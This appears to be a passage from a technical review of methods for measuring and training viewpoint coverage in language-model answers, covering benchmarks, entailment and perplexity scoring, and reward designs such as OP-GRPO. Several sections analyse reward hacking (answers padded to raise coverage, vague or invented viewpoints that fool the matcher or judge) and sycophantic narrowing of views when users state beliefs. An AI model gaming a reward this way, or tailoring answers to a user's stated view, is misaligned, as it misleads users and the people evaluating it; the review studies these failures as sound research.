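Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose using the judge to shortlist models before a human study. The judge's top six of these eight models include five of the six that people scored highest. A random six would include 4.5 on average, so the judge is a weak filter. Using it as a training reward would be riskier, because the policy would learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. In the form tested, the judge also needs people's ratings for every question, which a developer wouldn't have for thousands of training prompts.

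On the political questions, the judge scored three newer models, Grok 4 at 0.348, GPT-5.1 at 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini in the same analysis. The differences among Grok 4, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini are smaller than the judge's error on Claude. All three newer models date from 2025, and the Poole-Dayan and colleagues project page lists only the original eight models as assessed. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the models people use in late 2026, though the method can still be applied to those models.

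### Coverage and perceived neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with results from Model Slant, a 2025 study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41 across the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared. The researchers describe this as a potential trade-off.

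Seven models are too few to support this. The standard method for putting a confidence interval around a correlation $r$ from $n$ cases transforms it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $z$ is −0.44 with a standard error of 0.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.42 to 0.54, or −0.89 to 0.50 when converted back to correlations. The data are therefore compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or a moderate tendency for models with higher coverage to seem more neutral. The study also reports a Kendall correlation of −0.24, which is similarly inconclusive but simpler to interpret because it depends only on how the models compare in pairs. The model with higher coverage seemed more slanted in 13 of the 21 possible pairs and more neutral in the other eight.

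*Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a later paper on evaluating models, nevertheless cites the correlation as "proving" that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output. That conclusion is right even without the correlation, because a stock answer can seem neutral without giving either side's reasons. A developer should measure coverage and neutrality separately, without assuming that improving one will damage the other.

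### Checking answers against a written list

A reward has to score many thousands of new answers during training, too many to ask participants about each one. The usual substitute is to prepare a list of views in advance and have a program compare each answer with it. The score then depends on how good the list and the program are.

#### Entailment against listed values

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) used Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs situations with values relevant to them. It then used an entailment model to measure what percentage of the listed values an answer reflected. Fu and colleagues used the same procedure to evaluate the model they trained for coverage.

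This method can credit an answer that names a value without representing a viewpoint. If the list for assisted dying included "autonomy", the sentence "some people emphasise autonomy" might be enough for credit, even though it gives no argument. Both sides can also appeal to autonomy. An opponent might argue that a disabled person whose relatives press them to die isn't choosing freely. An answer also gets no credit for mentioning a value that the list omits. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that the Value Kaleidoscope data aren't grounded in the views of real people.

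They also have practical objections to entailment scoring. Their project began with it, but Poole-Dayan writes that it broke down on longer texts and couldn't handle sentences that made several claims. The scores also depend on the entailment model. Fu and colleagues scored the Modular Pluralism system with two entailment models at the same cut-off, and one of its scores was 31.4 with the first and 60.3 with the second. A statement such as "this model covers 60% of values" therefore means little by itself. Entailment scores may still be useful for comparing systems under identical settings, since Fu and colleagues' own method stayed ahead with both models.

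#### DebateQA's partial answers

*DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares answers with longer texts that include reasons. Its dataset has 2,941 debatable questions, each with several "partial answers" that each explain one point of view at length. For each question, the researchers retrieved three to five documents from web domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the points of view and wrote an explanation of each from the relevant documents. Three annotators then checked the results, and the researchers removed 767 partial answers that at least two of them found substandard.

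To score an answer $A$, a small language model reads it, followed by the instruction "Please restate." The program then measures how well that model predicts each partial answer $PA_i$:

$$\text{P.D.} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{PPL}(PA_i \mid A, \text{“Please restate.”})$$

P.D. stands for perspective diversity, and PPL for perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. If $A$ contains the content of a partial answer, the partial answer should be easier to predict, so a lower total is better.

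On 100 questions answered by five models, this method's rankings had a correlation of 0.825 with human rankings, even though it used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, to compute the perplexities. A method that used the much larger GPT-4o as a judge reached 0.706. Because the partial answers contain explanations, an answer with specific arguments also has an advantage over one that only says "critics disagree".

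But the total doesn't show which views are missing. It also grows with the number of partial answers, so scores aren't directly comparable across questions. An answer that raises a view only to dismiss it may still make the view's wording easier to predict, and so get credit for representing it.

The list can also contain near-duplicates. For the question of whether birth order influences personality, one partial answer is that it has no lasting effect on the "Big Five" traits, a standard set used by psychologists. Another is that it has no effect on four of the five. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates and Reddit discussions, found that language models systematically overestimate the number of viewpoints and misclassify passages that concede a point to the other side. Both errors could affect a viewpoint list or a judge's reading of an answer.

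#### PluralEval's claims from crowd discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, which takes its views from about 1,200 Reddit threads in communities that discuss economics, politics and personal disputes. The method splits comments into "atomic" opinions, each making a single claim, and groups similar ones into clusters. A language model then judges whether a response matches the summary of each cluster. PluralEval can measure precision as well as coverage, so a model doesn't automatically score higher by adding opinions that nobody in the thread expressed.

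The main test asks for a set number of opinions, such as ten, in a single response. This shows whether a model can list the range of views on request, but someone who simply asks whether assisted dying should be legal might get a much narrower answer. The views used for scoring also depend on who uses Reddit. A religious objection common among older people could be missing from a thread, and then leaving it out wouldn't lower a model's score.

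In the paper's published peer reviews, one reviewer also pointed out that nobody had shown that higher scores match what people perceive as greater pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that annotators would have to know all the crowd's viewpoints to judge this, which is hard to arrange. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking each person only about their own view.

In a check of 100 pairs, the judge model agreed with human raters 80% of the time on whether opinions matched. Most of its errors came from matching opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. The researchers argue that this leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models because it applies to all of them. That is reasonable for models that weren't trained on the score, but a model trained on it could learn to write vague opinions that the judge matches to several clusters.

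### When the user has already stated a view

Mundada and colleagues also found that coverage fell and opposing views were suppressed when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. In a separate test on personal disputes, GPT-4.1 had to judge which of two opinions was more popular. Its accuracy dropped from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why pooled results can hide this problem. If a model argues for assisted dying when users say they support it and against it when they say they oppose it, the pooled answers would represent both sides, but each user would have seen only their own opinion. A coverage test that uses only neutral questions would also miss this. A better test would ask each question neutrally, then once with each main view stated as the user's own, and report the lowest coverage alongside the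 average.

This matters less if the user has asked for one side's case, because they want a one-sided answer. The test should therefore state a belief without asking the model to argue for it.

### Coverage across many pieces of writing

Other studies measure coverage over a collection of texts, so they concern across-answer diversity. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, grouped the sentences in 1,000 human reviews of each book into clusters of similar points. They checked how many of the clusters appeared in reviews written by models, and in what proportions. Some models covered nearly the full range, but rarer points were still underrepresented compared with the human reviews.

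*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares how well models cover the range of human responses with how well one set of human responses covers another. On three open-ended tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction, every model tested covered less of the human range than other people did. Larger models had no consistent advantage, and pooling several models brought diminishing gains. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, increased coverage but also produced more responses outside the human range. An earlier version, *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, found the gap mainly at the edges of the human distribution. In the fan fiction, models missed more of the irregular writing and community-specific forms.

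None of this writing is about contested questions, and the range is measured by similarity of meaning, which can miss a difference in stance. But the human comparison would help interpret scores on OvertonBench, where the only upper limit is a perfect score of 1. If well-informed people trying to represent everyone scored only 0.6, the models' 0.39 would look less poor.

### Accuracy, proportion and sameness between questions

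An answer can get a high coverage score and still contain factual errors. DebateQA illustrates its method with the question of how crop circles form, and one of the extracted points of view is that extraterrestrials left them. An answer that explained this view sympathetically would probably score higher. Xu and colleagues accept factual accuracy as a legitimate standard but chose to focus on how answers deal with debate.

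Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting precision, which they call validity, alongside coverage. An answer on assisted dying that presented eight distinct views, including four of the five on the list, would have a coverage of 0.8 but a validity of 0.5. Reporting validity discourages padding an answer with invented positions, but it doesn't catch a popular false belief, such as the one about vaccines, if that belief is on the list.

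Coverage is also a poor measure of how much attention each view gets. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured both in models' reasoning about clinical cases. When the researchers weighted values by physicians' responses, the models averaged 0.85 for mentioning the relevant values but only 0.62 for emphasis, because they consistently favoured some values over others. OvertonBench's weighted score gives more credit for views with more holders, but an answer could still earn credit for two views while spending five paragraphs on one and a sentence on the other, provided both groups felt represented.

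Finally, all these methods for scoring a single answer treat each question separately and then average the results. None compares answers across questions, so a model can use the same opening and layout for assisted dying and nuclear power without losing points. OvertonBench's participants were unlikely to notice such repetition, since each read only three answers from any one model. DebateQA's second score, dispute awareness, checks whether an answer acknowledges that the question is debatable, so a model could pass every time by starting each answer with the same sentence.

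## Building a reward for covering several views in one answer

A developer who can measure coverage can also train for it if the measurement is fast enough to run on every answer the policy samples. Fu and colleagues do this by counting how many viewpoints on a prepared list an answer matches. In *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to grade the whole answer for neutrality, without a list. The two rewards favour different answers, and a policy can raise its score on either without helping the reader.

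### Counting viewpoints with OP-GRPO

Fu and colleagues call their method OP-GRPO, short for Overton Pluralistic GRPO. Most of the work is in building the list of viewpoints and the program that compares answers with it.

#### Cleaning the reference viewpoints

The lists come from ValuePrism, the dataset behind the Value Kaleidoscope entailment scores. For each situation, such as playing video games when there is no work to do, it lists values, rights and duties. Fu and colleagues rewrote each one as a line with the viewpoint's name followed by an explanation.

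Many lists made the same point twice, because a value, a right and a duty can all express one idea. If the list for assisted dying contained both "autonomy" and "the right to choose", an answer would have to repeat itself to get full marks. The researchers cleaned the lists in three steps:

1. A small similarity model flags pairs of explanations that score above 0.65 for similarity of meaning.
2. A language model, Qwen3-14B, judges each flagged pair three times. If it calls the pair a duplicate at least twice, one of the two explanations goes.
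3. Situations left with one or two viewpoints are dropped. For those with three or four, Qwen3-14B writes more until there are five, and annotators review and lightly edit the additions.

Cleaning reduced the number of situations from 31,028 to 30,781 and raised the share containing no duplicates from 48.0% to 90.8%. The second percentage may be slightly too high, since the check used the same kinds of model as the cleaning.

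Fu and colleagues call the results "human reference perspectives", which overstates how much people contributed. A language model generated the viewpoints in ValuePrism, and people then checked them. The researchers acknowledge that the data may lean towards the values of majority groups. Reviewers can reject a bad entry, but they are less likely to notice a missing one, such as an objection from a small group of disabled people.

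#### Matching an answer to the list

The policy writes a list of viewpoints, then a summary in prose. To score the list, a program has to determine which lines express which reference viewpoints.

It uses Sentence-BERT, a small model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. The standard version tends to rate two sentences as similar when they only share a subject, so Fu and colleagues trained it further on 15,328 sets of three sentences: a viewpoint, a duplicate of it, and a different viewpoint on the same question. The training pushes the viewpoint closer to its duplicate than to the different viewpoint.

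The simplest way to match would be to assign each line to the reference viewpoint most like it, but then several lines could match the same one. Fu and colleagues allow only one-to-one matches:

1. Replace common words from the question with placeholders, so that two lines don't seem alike just because both mention assisted dying.
2. Discard every pairing with a similarity below 0.70.
3. Take the most similar pairing left. If each side is the other's best match, accept it and remove both from further matching.
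4. Repeat until no valid pairing remains.

To test the matcher, the researchers paraphrased reference viewpoints and checked whether it could identify the originals. It got every match right on 94.4% of questions, compared with 72.8% for the simple method with an untuned model and 81.6% for the best of four language models used as judges. It was also about 16 times faster than that judge. But the matcher probably makes more mistakes during training, because a policy's own lines can be vaguer than a deliberate paraphrase.

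#### The three parts of the reward

The program then calculates two rates for an answer $a$:

$$r_{\text{cov}}(a) = \frac{\text{reference viewpoints matched}}{\text{reference viewpoints on the list}}, \qquad r_{\text{uniq}}(a) = \frac{\text{distinct lines in the answer}}{\text{all lines in the answer}}$$

For the second rate, lines that are too similar to one another count as one. Each rate earns points in steps:

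- **Coverage (up to 1.5):** 0.3 for any match at all, and another 0.3 on reaching each of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
- **Uniqueness (up to 0.3):** 0.1 above 60%, 0.2 above 80%, and 0.3 at 100%.
- **Format (up to 0.2):** 0.1 for marking off the list and the summary correctly, 0.05 for lines that follow the template, and 0.05 for using the viewpoints' names again in the summary. Near-duplicate lines cost 0.2, though the format score can't fall below zero.

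The total reward is the sum, so the maximum is 2.0. Fu and colleagues use steps to keep the policy from optimizing for tiny changes in the similarity scores.

Suppose the list for assisted dying has six viewpoints: personal autonomy, relief of suffering, pressure on vulnerable people, the sanctity of life, strict safeguards, and keeping doctors out of the process. The table shows a five-line answer and similarity scores, both invented.

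| Line in the answer | Closest reference viewpoint | Similarity | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent adults should control how their lives end | Personal autonomy | 0.88 | Yes |
| People have a right to choose the manner of their death | Personal autonomy | 0.81 | No, already taken |
| Disabled and elderly people may feel they ought to die | Pressure on vulnerable people | 0.79 | Yes |
| Many religions teach that only God may end a life | Sanctity of life | 0.84 | Yes |
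| Legalisation might affect what health services spend on care | Relief of suffering | 0.52 | No, too low |

The answer matches three of six viewpoints, so it earns 0.9 for 50% coverage. Its first two lines make the same point, so four of its five lines are distinct. That is exactly 80%, which earns 0.1 for uniqueness. If the format is right and the repeated point is worded differently enough to avoid the separate penalty, the answer earns another 0.2 for format, for a total of 1.2.

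Deleting the second line would raise uniqueness to 100% and the total to 1.4. Replacing it with the argument for keeping doctors out would also raise coverage to 67%, for a total of 1.7. If GRPO compared just these three answers, their advantages would be about −1.1, −0.2 and +1.3, and the update would favour the one with the additional view.

The same arithmetic shows two weaknesses. First, an answer that covers five of the six viewpoints already earns the full 1.5, so adding the sixth doesn't raise the reward. If the list has five viewpoints, covering four earns the full reward. The omitted view will often be the rarest one, because the policy is least likely to produce it.

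Second, the reward doesn't discourage viewpoints that aren't on the list. If the original answer added a sixth line with a position that nobody holds, its coverage would stay at 50%, but five of its six lines would be distinct. This would raise the uniqueness reward from 0.1 to 0.2 and the total to 1.3. The reward has no term for validity, which Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting alongside coverage.

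#### Results on two tests

The policy has to learn the format before reinforcement learning, so Fu and colleagues first trained it with supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 example answers that Qwen3-14B wrote from the reference lists. They then ran GRPO on 12,000 situations.

They tested the trained models on 2,000 held-out situations from the same dataset. An entailment model estimated how likely an answer was to express a reference viewpoint, and the score is the average of these estimates, out of 100. They also tested the models on the 60 questions of OvertonBench.

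| System | Fu and colleagues' test set | OvertonBench, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |

On the first test, the small trained model beat GPT-5.4 by eight points. This lead is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test lists come from the same source as the training lists, and the trained model had practised producing their particular mix of values, rights and duties. GPT-5.4's prompt suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, so an answer could follow it well and still miss much of the list.

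GPT-5.4 led by 0.013 on the 60 outside questions, which is too small a gap to mean much. Comparing Qwen3-8B before and after training is more useful. Training raised its score from 0.337 to 0.428 on these questions, which came from a different source, so the policy learned something that carries over.

Fu and colleagues changed the scoring, however. The original judge estimates whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents them, while theirs checks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. This is a sensible response to dilution, but it makes the test more favourable to answers that list many positions. Their scores therefore aren't comparable with the benchmark's published ones.

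The coverage reward is also limited because it depends only on the list, while a user would read the summary. Coverage in the summaries rose during training, according to the entailment scores, but the reward wouldn't penalise a policy for leaving a matched viewpoint out of the summary, apart from the 0.05 for reusing names.

#### What happens without each part

Fu and colleagues tested what the uniqueness reward contributes by retraining a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different reward weights. The table gives the results for situations with five reference viewpoints.

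| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Coverage score | Uniqueness score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 53.9 | 91.4 |
| 5 to 1 (the version they chose) | 54.6 | 97.7 |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 98.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 99.0 |

When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, the answers also kept growing after about the 20th training step. An extra line can raise coverage and never lowers it, so training favors longer answers. Fu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. The longer answers didn't cover more on the test. With the uniqueness reward, the length stabilized without any explicit limit beyond a cap of 8,000 tokens.

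Too much weight on uniqueness, by contrast, reduces coverage. A two-line answer gets a perfect uniqueness rate if the lines are different, however many viewpoints it leaves out. At equal weights, coverage fell by about 11 points while uniqueness rose by 1.3 points.

Matching quality made a bigger difference. Without one-to-one matching, the coverage score fell from 54.6 to 39.4. With one-to-one matching but an untuned similarity model, it was 42.0, and with neither one-to-one matching nor tuning, it was 30.1. A developer with limited time should probably check the matcher before adjusting the weights.

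A model trained with the full reward still produces some repetition and padding. In one published example, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, the trained model lists 13 viewpoints. Four make overlapping objections, based on the rule of law, the right to property, the duty not to steal and the duty to uphold the law. Another is that the theft might invade officials' privacy, which few people would consider a main concern.

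### Grading the neutrality of the whole answer

Hoffmann and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind started with far less data. Four writers produced 300 pairs of questions and answers on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States. They made some answers one-sided, because a reward model also needs examples of bad answers. Three to five raters from a pool of four in-house experts and ten trained crowdworkers then scored each answer from 0 to 5 for "neutral point of view", a standard adapted from Wikipedia.

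An answer that covers only one side, or insults the other, scores between 0 and 1. A neutral but uninformative answer scores between 2 and 3, and a neutral, well-written answer scores 4 or more.

A longer version of the paper, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists all the topics. The training topics include euthanasia and assisted suicide, and the 30 held out for testing include nuclear energy. The researchers left out topics with a scientific consensus, so a question about vaccines and autism wouldn't qualify. Because they decided before training which questions were open, their results don't show whether the model can recognise a settled one.

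They also departed from Wikipedia by not ranking scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. That may suit assisted dying, but it is riskier for nuclear power, because an answer could give equal weight to a measured emission figure and a widespread fear.

#### Training on 300 examples

Training all of a large network on 300 examples would invite overfitting, where the model does well on the topics it has seen and worse on new ones. Hoffmann and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. They did this in three stages on a model with about 20 billion parameters:

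1. Train a reward model to predict the ratings of all 300 answers.
2. Fine-tune the policy on the 132 answers with the highest ratings.
3. Run reinforcement learning for 2,000 steps, with the reward model scoring the policy's answers.

They call the last stage parameter-efficient reinforcement learning. To test the result, they applied ten question templates to each of the 119 topics, which gave 1,190 questions, and had language models judge the answers.

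One judge decided whether an answer was neutral. This is a low bar, so the researchers looked for features that separate great answers from merely sufficient ones. Their linguists identified seven features, and two proved useful:

- **Supportive details** are facts, statistics, examples or historical context that back up the main arguments.
- **Oversimplification** means presenting a complex issue in terms that are too basic, for example by reducing several positions to two.

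The table combines the results for trained and new topics. Every method also received an instruction to write neutrally.

| Method | Neutral | Has supportive details | Avoids oversimplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.3% | 35.3% | 42.1% |
| Best of ten answers, chosen by the reward model | 86.9% | 69.7% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 97.1% | 60.3% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF, updating all parameters | 96.4% | 78.7% | 62.1% |
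| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, both with LoRA | 99.1% | 85.2% | 91.4% |

Hoffmann and colleagues highlight reinforcement learning's improvement over fine-tuning with LoRA in neutrality (97.06% to 99.08%), supportive details (60.25% to 85.21%) and avoiding oversimplification (68.74% to 91.43%). But fine-tuning was the strongest alternative only on neutrality. Choosing the best of ten answers from the original model already avoided oversimplification 84.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning still improved the answers, but by less than the comparison with fine-tuning suggests.

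Starting from the fine-tuned policy was essential. Without that stage, parameter-efficient reinforcement learning reached only about 84% on neutrality. Training a small number of parameters also helped on new topics. With ordinary RLHF, the share of answers with supportive details fell from 84% on trained topics to 63% on new ones, while with LoRA it was 85% on trained topics and 86% on new ones.

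#### What the grade misses

Some of the published ratings suggest that this reward would not penalize a stock layout. One answer about the drinking age says only that there are two main points of view and gives each a couple of sentences, beginning "On one side" and "On the other side". Raters gave it a 4, and they gave only 4.33 to an answer with more specific information about brain development and the age of legal adulthood.

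More detail doesn't necessarily mean better coverage either. Asked about gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, the fine-tuned model gave two reasons each for opponents and supporters. After reinforcement learning, it said more about the practice's effects, dated the Supreme Court ruling that both versions mention, and added a count of states with laws against gerrymandering, but it fitted both sides into a single sentence. Hoffmann and colleagues present the second answer as an improvement, and it is more informative about the practice, but a reader who wanted to know why people disagree would have learned more from the first.

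The details may also be false. The people who wrote the training examples had sources for their facts, but the judge for supportive details doesn't check whether a statistic is true. Hoffmann and colleagues found invented facts in the trained model's answers and suggest combining their method with separate techniques to reduce them. On a question such as nuclear power, where figures matter a lot, the reward should include a check for factual accuracy.

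The reward also poorly serves users who want only one side's case, such as someone preparing for a debate on assisted dying. Three of the ten test templates are direct requests for this; in one, for example, the user opposes something and wants arguments against it. The ratings don't account for whether a question was slanted, so a model scores well by presenting both sides anyway. In one example, a user asks for arguments against online anonymity. The original model supplies them, while the fine-tuned version adds arguments in favour. A neutrality score of 99% across all the templates therefore means that the fine-tuned model almost always answers such requests with a survey of views.

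### Combining several models

A developer can also get several viewpoints into an answer without rewarding coverage. In *Modular Pluralism*, smaller "community" models each generate comments on a question, and a larger model summarises them. The standard version has six community models trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media.

The larger model needs no further training, so this works even with a commercial model whose parameters are secret. It is also easy to extend. If answers about assisted dying kept omitting disabled people's objections, a developer could add a community model trained on their writing. When *Modular Pluralism* tested this kind of repair on opinion surveys, adding a model trained on texts about Asian or African culture brought the system's answers 5% to 7% closer to those of people in the countries concerned.

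The researchers report that the system covered 68.5% more of the listed values on average. They also found that simply telling a model to reflect diverse values often produced rigid answers built on "on one hand" and "on the other". They say their own system avoided this because the larger model had varied comments to work with.

However, the final answer can omit a community model's viewpoint. Only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected in it, according to an entailment model, and about a third of the sentences came from the larger model alone. Adding a community model therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that its viewpoint will appear. Each question also requires running seven models instead of one.

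The advantage over prompting didn't extend to health questions. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested eight post-trained models on 1,649 health situations. With all eight, a prompt that asked for several values covered more of them than Modular Pluralism did. ChatGPT's coverage was 32.2% with the prompt and 18.1% with Modular Pluralism. Shetty and colleagues found that the community models' comments missed many of the relevant values, which isn't surprising for models trained on political news and Reddit. Assisted dying is a health question as well as a political one, so a developer would need community models that also cover medicine and disability.

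### Training a model to reason from several roles

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, apply a similar idea to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Their method, MultiRole-R1, has the model think of people who would disagree about a question and reason from the position of each in turn. They settled on three roles because further ones added fewer new opinions. After supervised fine-tuning on 2,700 examples, they used GRPO with a reward that combines accuracy and diversity:

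$$R = \delta R_{\text{acc}} + (1-\delta) R_{\text{div}}$$

Accuracy rose by an average of 14.1% on the kinds of task used in training and 7.64% on others. Fine-tuning on several roles contributed more to the gain than reinforcement learning did.

This is evidence that considering several people's positions can improve an answer, but it doesn't provide a reward for coverage. The accuracy term requires a correct answer, either one for everyone or one for each role, so it can't score answers about assisted dying. The diversity term measures variation in words and structure, so a policy could raise it by rephrasing one argument. It also added little in most experiments. For one model, accuracy on ethical dilemmas was lower with the diversity term (66.8%) than without it (69.5%).

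### Choosing between a count and a grade

The strongest reason to count viewpoints is that the designer decides which ones get credit. The designer can keep false claims about vaccines off the list of viewpoints, and a program can detect when an answer leaves out the case for keeping doctors out of assisted dying. A graded reward guarantees neither, and raters may judge an answer neutral when it omits a position they have never thought about.

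Grading better distinguishes answers that explain a view from those that only name it. It also needs much less preparation. Hoffmann and colleagues used 300 ratings to build a reward that carried over to topics without any examples, whereas Fu and colleagues needed a list for every training question.

A graded reward is only as accurate as its grader, though. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested automatic graders on summaries of political views. Annotators marked the key points in 50 source articles. The researchers then built 370 summaries with known numbers of relevant and false points, so they could calculate each summary's true coverage and its true faithfulness, which is the share of its points that the source supports.

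A prompted language model's scores correlated best with the true coverage scores, at 0.71, compared with 0.53 for BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words. But BERTScore picked the better of two summaries of the same article 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the language model. The second result matters more for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same question. On faithfulness, the language model picked the better summary 54% of the time, barely above chance, while a specialised fact-checking model did so 77% of the time.

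This test used a small Mistral language model, and current models would probably do better. Even so, Ri and colleagues found that measures of coverage were poor measures of faithfulness and vice versa, so a developer shouldn't expect a single grade to capture both.

A reward could combine the two approaches by grading each viewpoint on the list separately:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{b}{K}$$

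In this formula, $m$ is the number of viewpoints on the list, and $g_j$ is a grade from 0 to 1 for how well the answer gives the reasons that holders of viewpoint $j$ would give. Of the answer's $K$ lines, $b$ present a position that is neither on the list nor held by any real group, and λ sets the penalty for them. Under this reward, a bare mention of autonomy might score 0.2 instead of 1, and an invented position would lower the total. The line about health spending in the earlier example would not be penalized, because some people do raise that concern.

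Neither Fu and colleagues nor Hoffmann and colleagues tested such a combination, and it would take a lot of computation. With six viewpoints and 64 sampled answers, a judge model would have to make 384 assessments for each training question, not counting checks for positions that aren't on the list.

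## How a coverage reward produces stock answers, and how to detect them

Like the coverage measures, those 384 assessments would treat each question separately. The argument that a coverage reward leads to stock answers has three premises:

1. The reward scores one answer at a time.
2. An answer that lists the views scores at least as well as one that argues for a position.
3. Reusing a layout costs nothing.

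If all three hold, one layout can earn the highest reward on every question.

### From the reward to the template

Suppose the list for assisted dying has three views. An answer that presents all three has a coverage of 1, while an answer that argues for one has a coverage of 1/3, however good the argument is. If GRPO compares one answer that presents all three views with three single-view answers, the mean coverage is 0.5, and the advantages are about +1.7 for the first answer and −0.6 for each of the others. If a policy argued for a different view each time, its users as a group would see all three views, but its average coverage would still be 1/3.

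Now treat an answer to question $x$ as a layout $\ell$ filled with content $c$. If the reward depends only on which views the content includes, then

$$\max_c R(x,\ell,c) = 1 \quad \text{for every layout } \ell \text{ with room for all the views}$$

Policies that use one layout everywhere and policies that vary their layouts can therefore both be optimal. Because the reward doesn't favour either kind, smaller influences determine which one training produces. The reference model may already favour one layout, and chance can amplify that preference, as it did among equally correct answers in Lochab and colleagues' simulation. Training also reinforces layouts more often than arguments, because a layout such as "supporters say, critics say" can raise the reward on thousands of questions, while a point about palliative care can raise it on only a few. Nobody has measured this difference for viewpoint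 answers, but it would help a slightly favoured layout to spread.

Stock reasons can spread in the same way if the lists overlap. Suppose every list has five views, and three of them are always versions of freedom, fairness and safety. A policy that wrote those three every time would reach 60% coverage, which earns 1.2 of the 1.5 coverage points in OP-GRPO. Adding a fourth view, which takes some knowledge of the subject, would earn only 0.3 points more.

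OP-GRPO's matcher may make this easier because it masks words from the question that also show what a reason is about. Without them, "people should be free to choose" may look much the same whatever the choice is.

### Why an extra view costs nothing

If the list has $m$ views and an extra line has probability $p$ of matching one that the answer hasn't covered yet, the line raises expected coverage by $p/m$. This is never negative, so adding a line is always worth trying. In their appendix, Fu and colleagues explicitly cover the case where an answer has more lines than the list has views, and the matching leaves out the surplus lines.

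This flaw connects stock answers with false balance. Suppose the designer's vaccine list is correct and has one entry, the finding that vaccines don't cause autism. The table compares three policies on that question and on assisted dying. Precision is the share of the views in an answer that belong there.

| Policy | Assisted dying: coverage | Vaccines: coverage | Vaccines: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
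| Always states one position | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Always surveys supporters and critics | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Surveys open questions and states the finding on settled ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A coverage reward gives the same score to a policy that surveys viewpoints on every question and to one that recognises when a question is settled. Training therefore does not push the model to distinguish settled questions from open ones, and surveying every question is the simpler policy.

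The problem is worse in OP-GRPO, where every training list has at least five viewpoints, so the policy is never trained on a question with one right answer. Hoffmann and colleagues' training also lacks such questions. Leaving out settled questions avoids directly rewarding false views, but it also means that nothing in the reward discourages the policy from listing several viewpoints when a user asks a settled question.

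### How well the premises hold

Scoring answers as a group, rather than one at a time, is harder than it looks with GRPO. GRPO subtracts the mean score for each question, so any penalty that falls equally on all the answers to that question cancels out. For example, if a designer deducted 0.5 from all 64 answers about nuclear power because they resembled the answers about assisted dying, the advantages wouldn't change. A penalty for sameness works only if it lowers the scores of some answers in the group more than others.

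Whether a list scores higher than an argued position depends on the measure. People in the OvertonBench study may have marked answers down for diluting their view, and a reward based on such ratings could favour a one-sided answer. A reward that scores the reasons given for each view can also favour one. If a bare mention earns 0.2 and full reasons earn 1, an answer that only mentions three views averages 0.2, while an answer that argues fully for one and omits the others averages 1/3. But an answer with full reasons for all three still scores 1, and a developer who wants Overton pluralism should be glad to reward it. Favouring lists is harmful mainly when a thin list scores as well as a good one.

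OP-GRPO rewards reusing a layout rather than just leaving it unpenalized, because its format reward gives points for a fixed sentence pattern. The format reward is small, but it can determine the update when the answers in a group tie on everything else.

Users read the prose summary rather than the patterned lines, but the summaries are also formulaic in the two full answers that Fu and colleagues publish. One answer is about playing video games when there is no work to do, and the other is about stealing from a corrupt government. Both list exactly six values, then some rights, then some duties, and both include a right to privacy. Both summaries then go through the points in the same order. The video game summary also contains the phrase "each highlighting different values and priorities", which appears word for word in a third sample, about whether a Christian should drink alcohol.

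Three samples are too few to show how common this pattern is. It may come from the supervised examples rather than from reinforcement learning, since the dataset sorts viewpoints into values, rights and duties.

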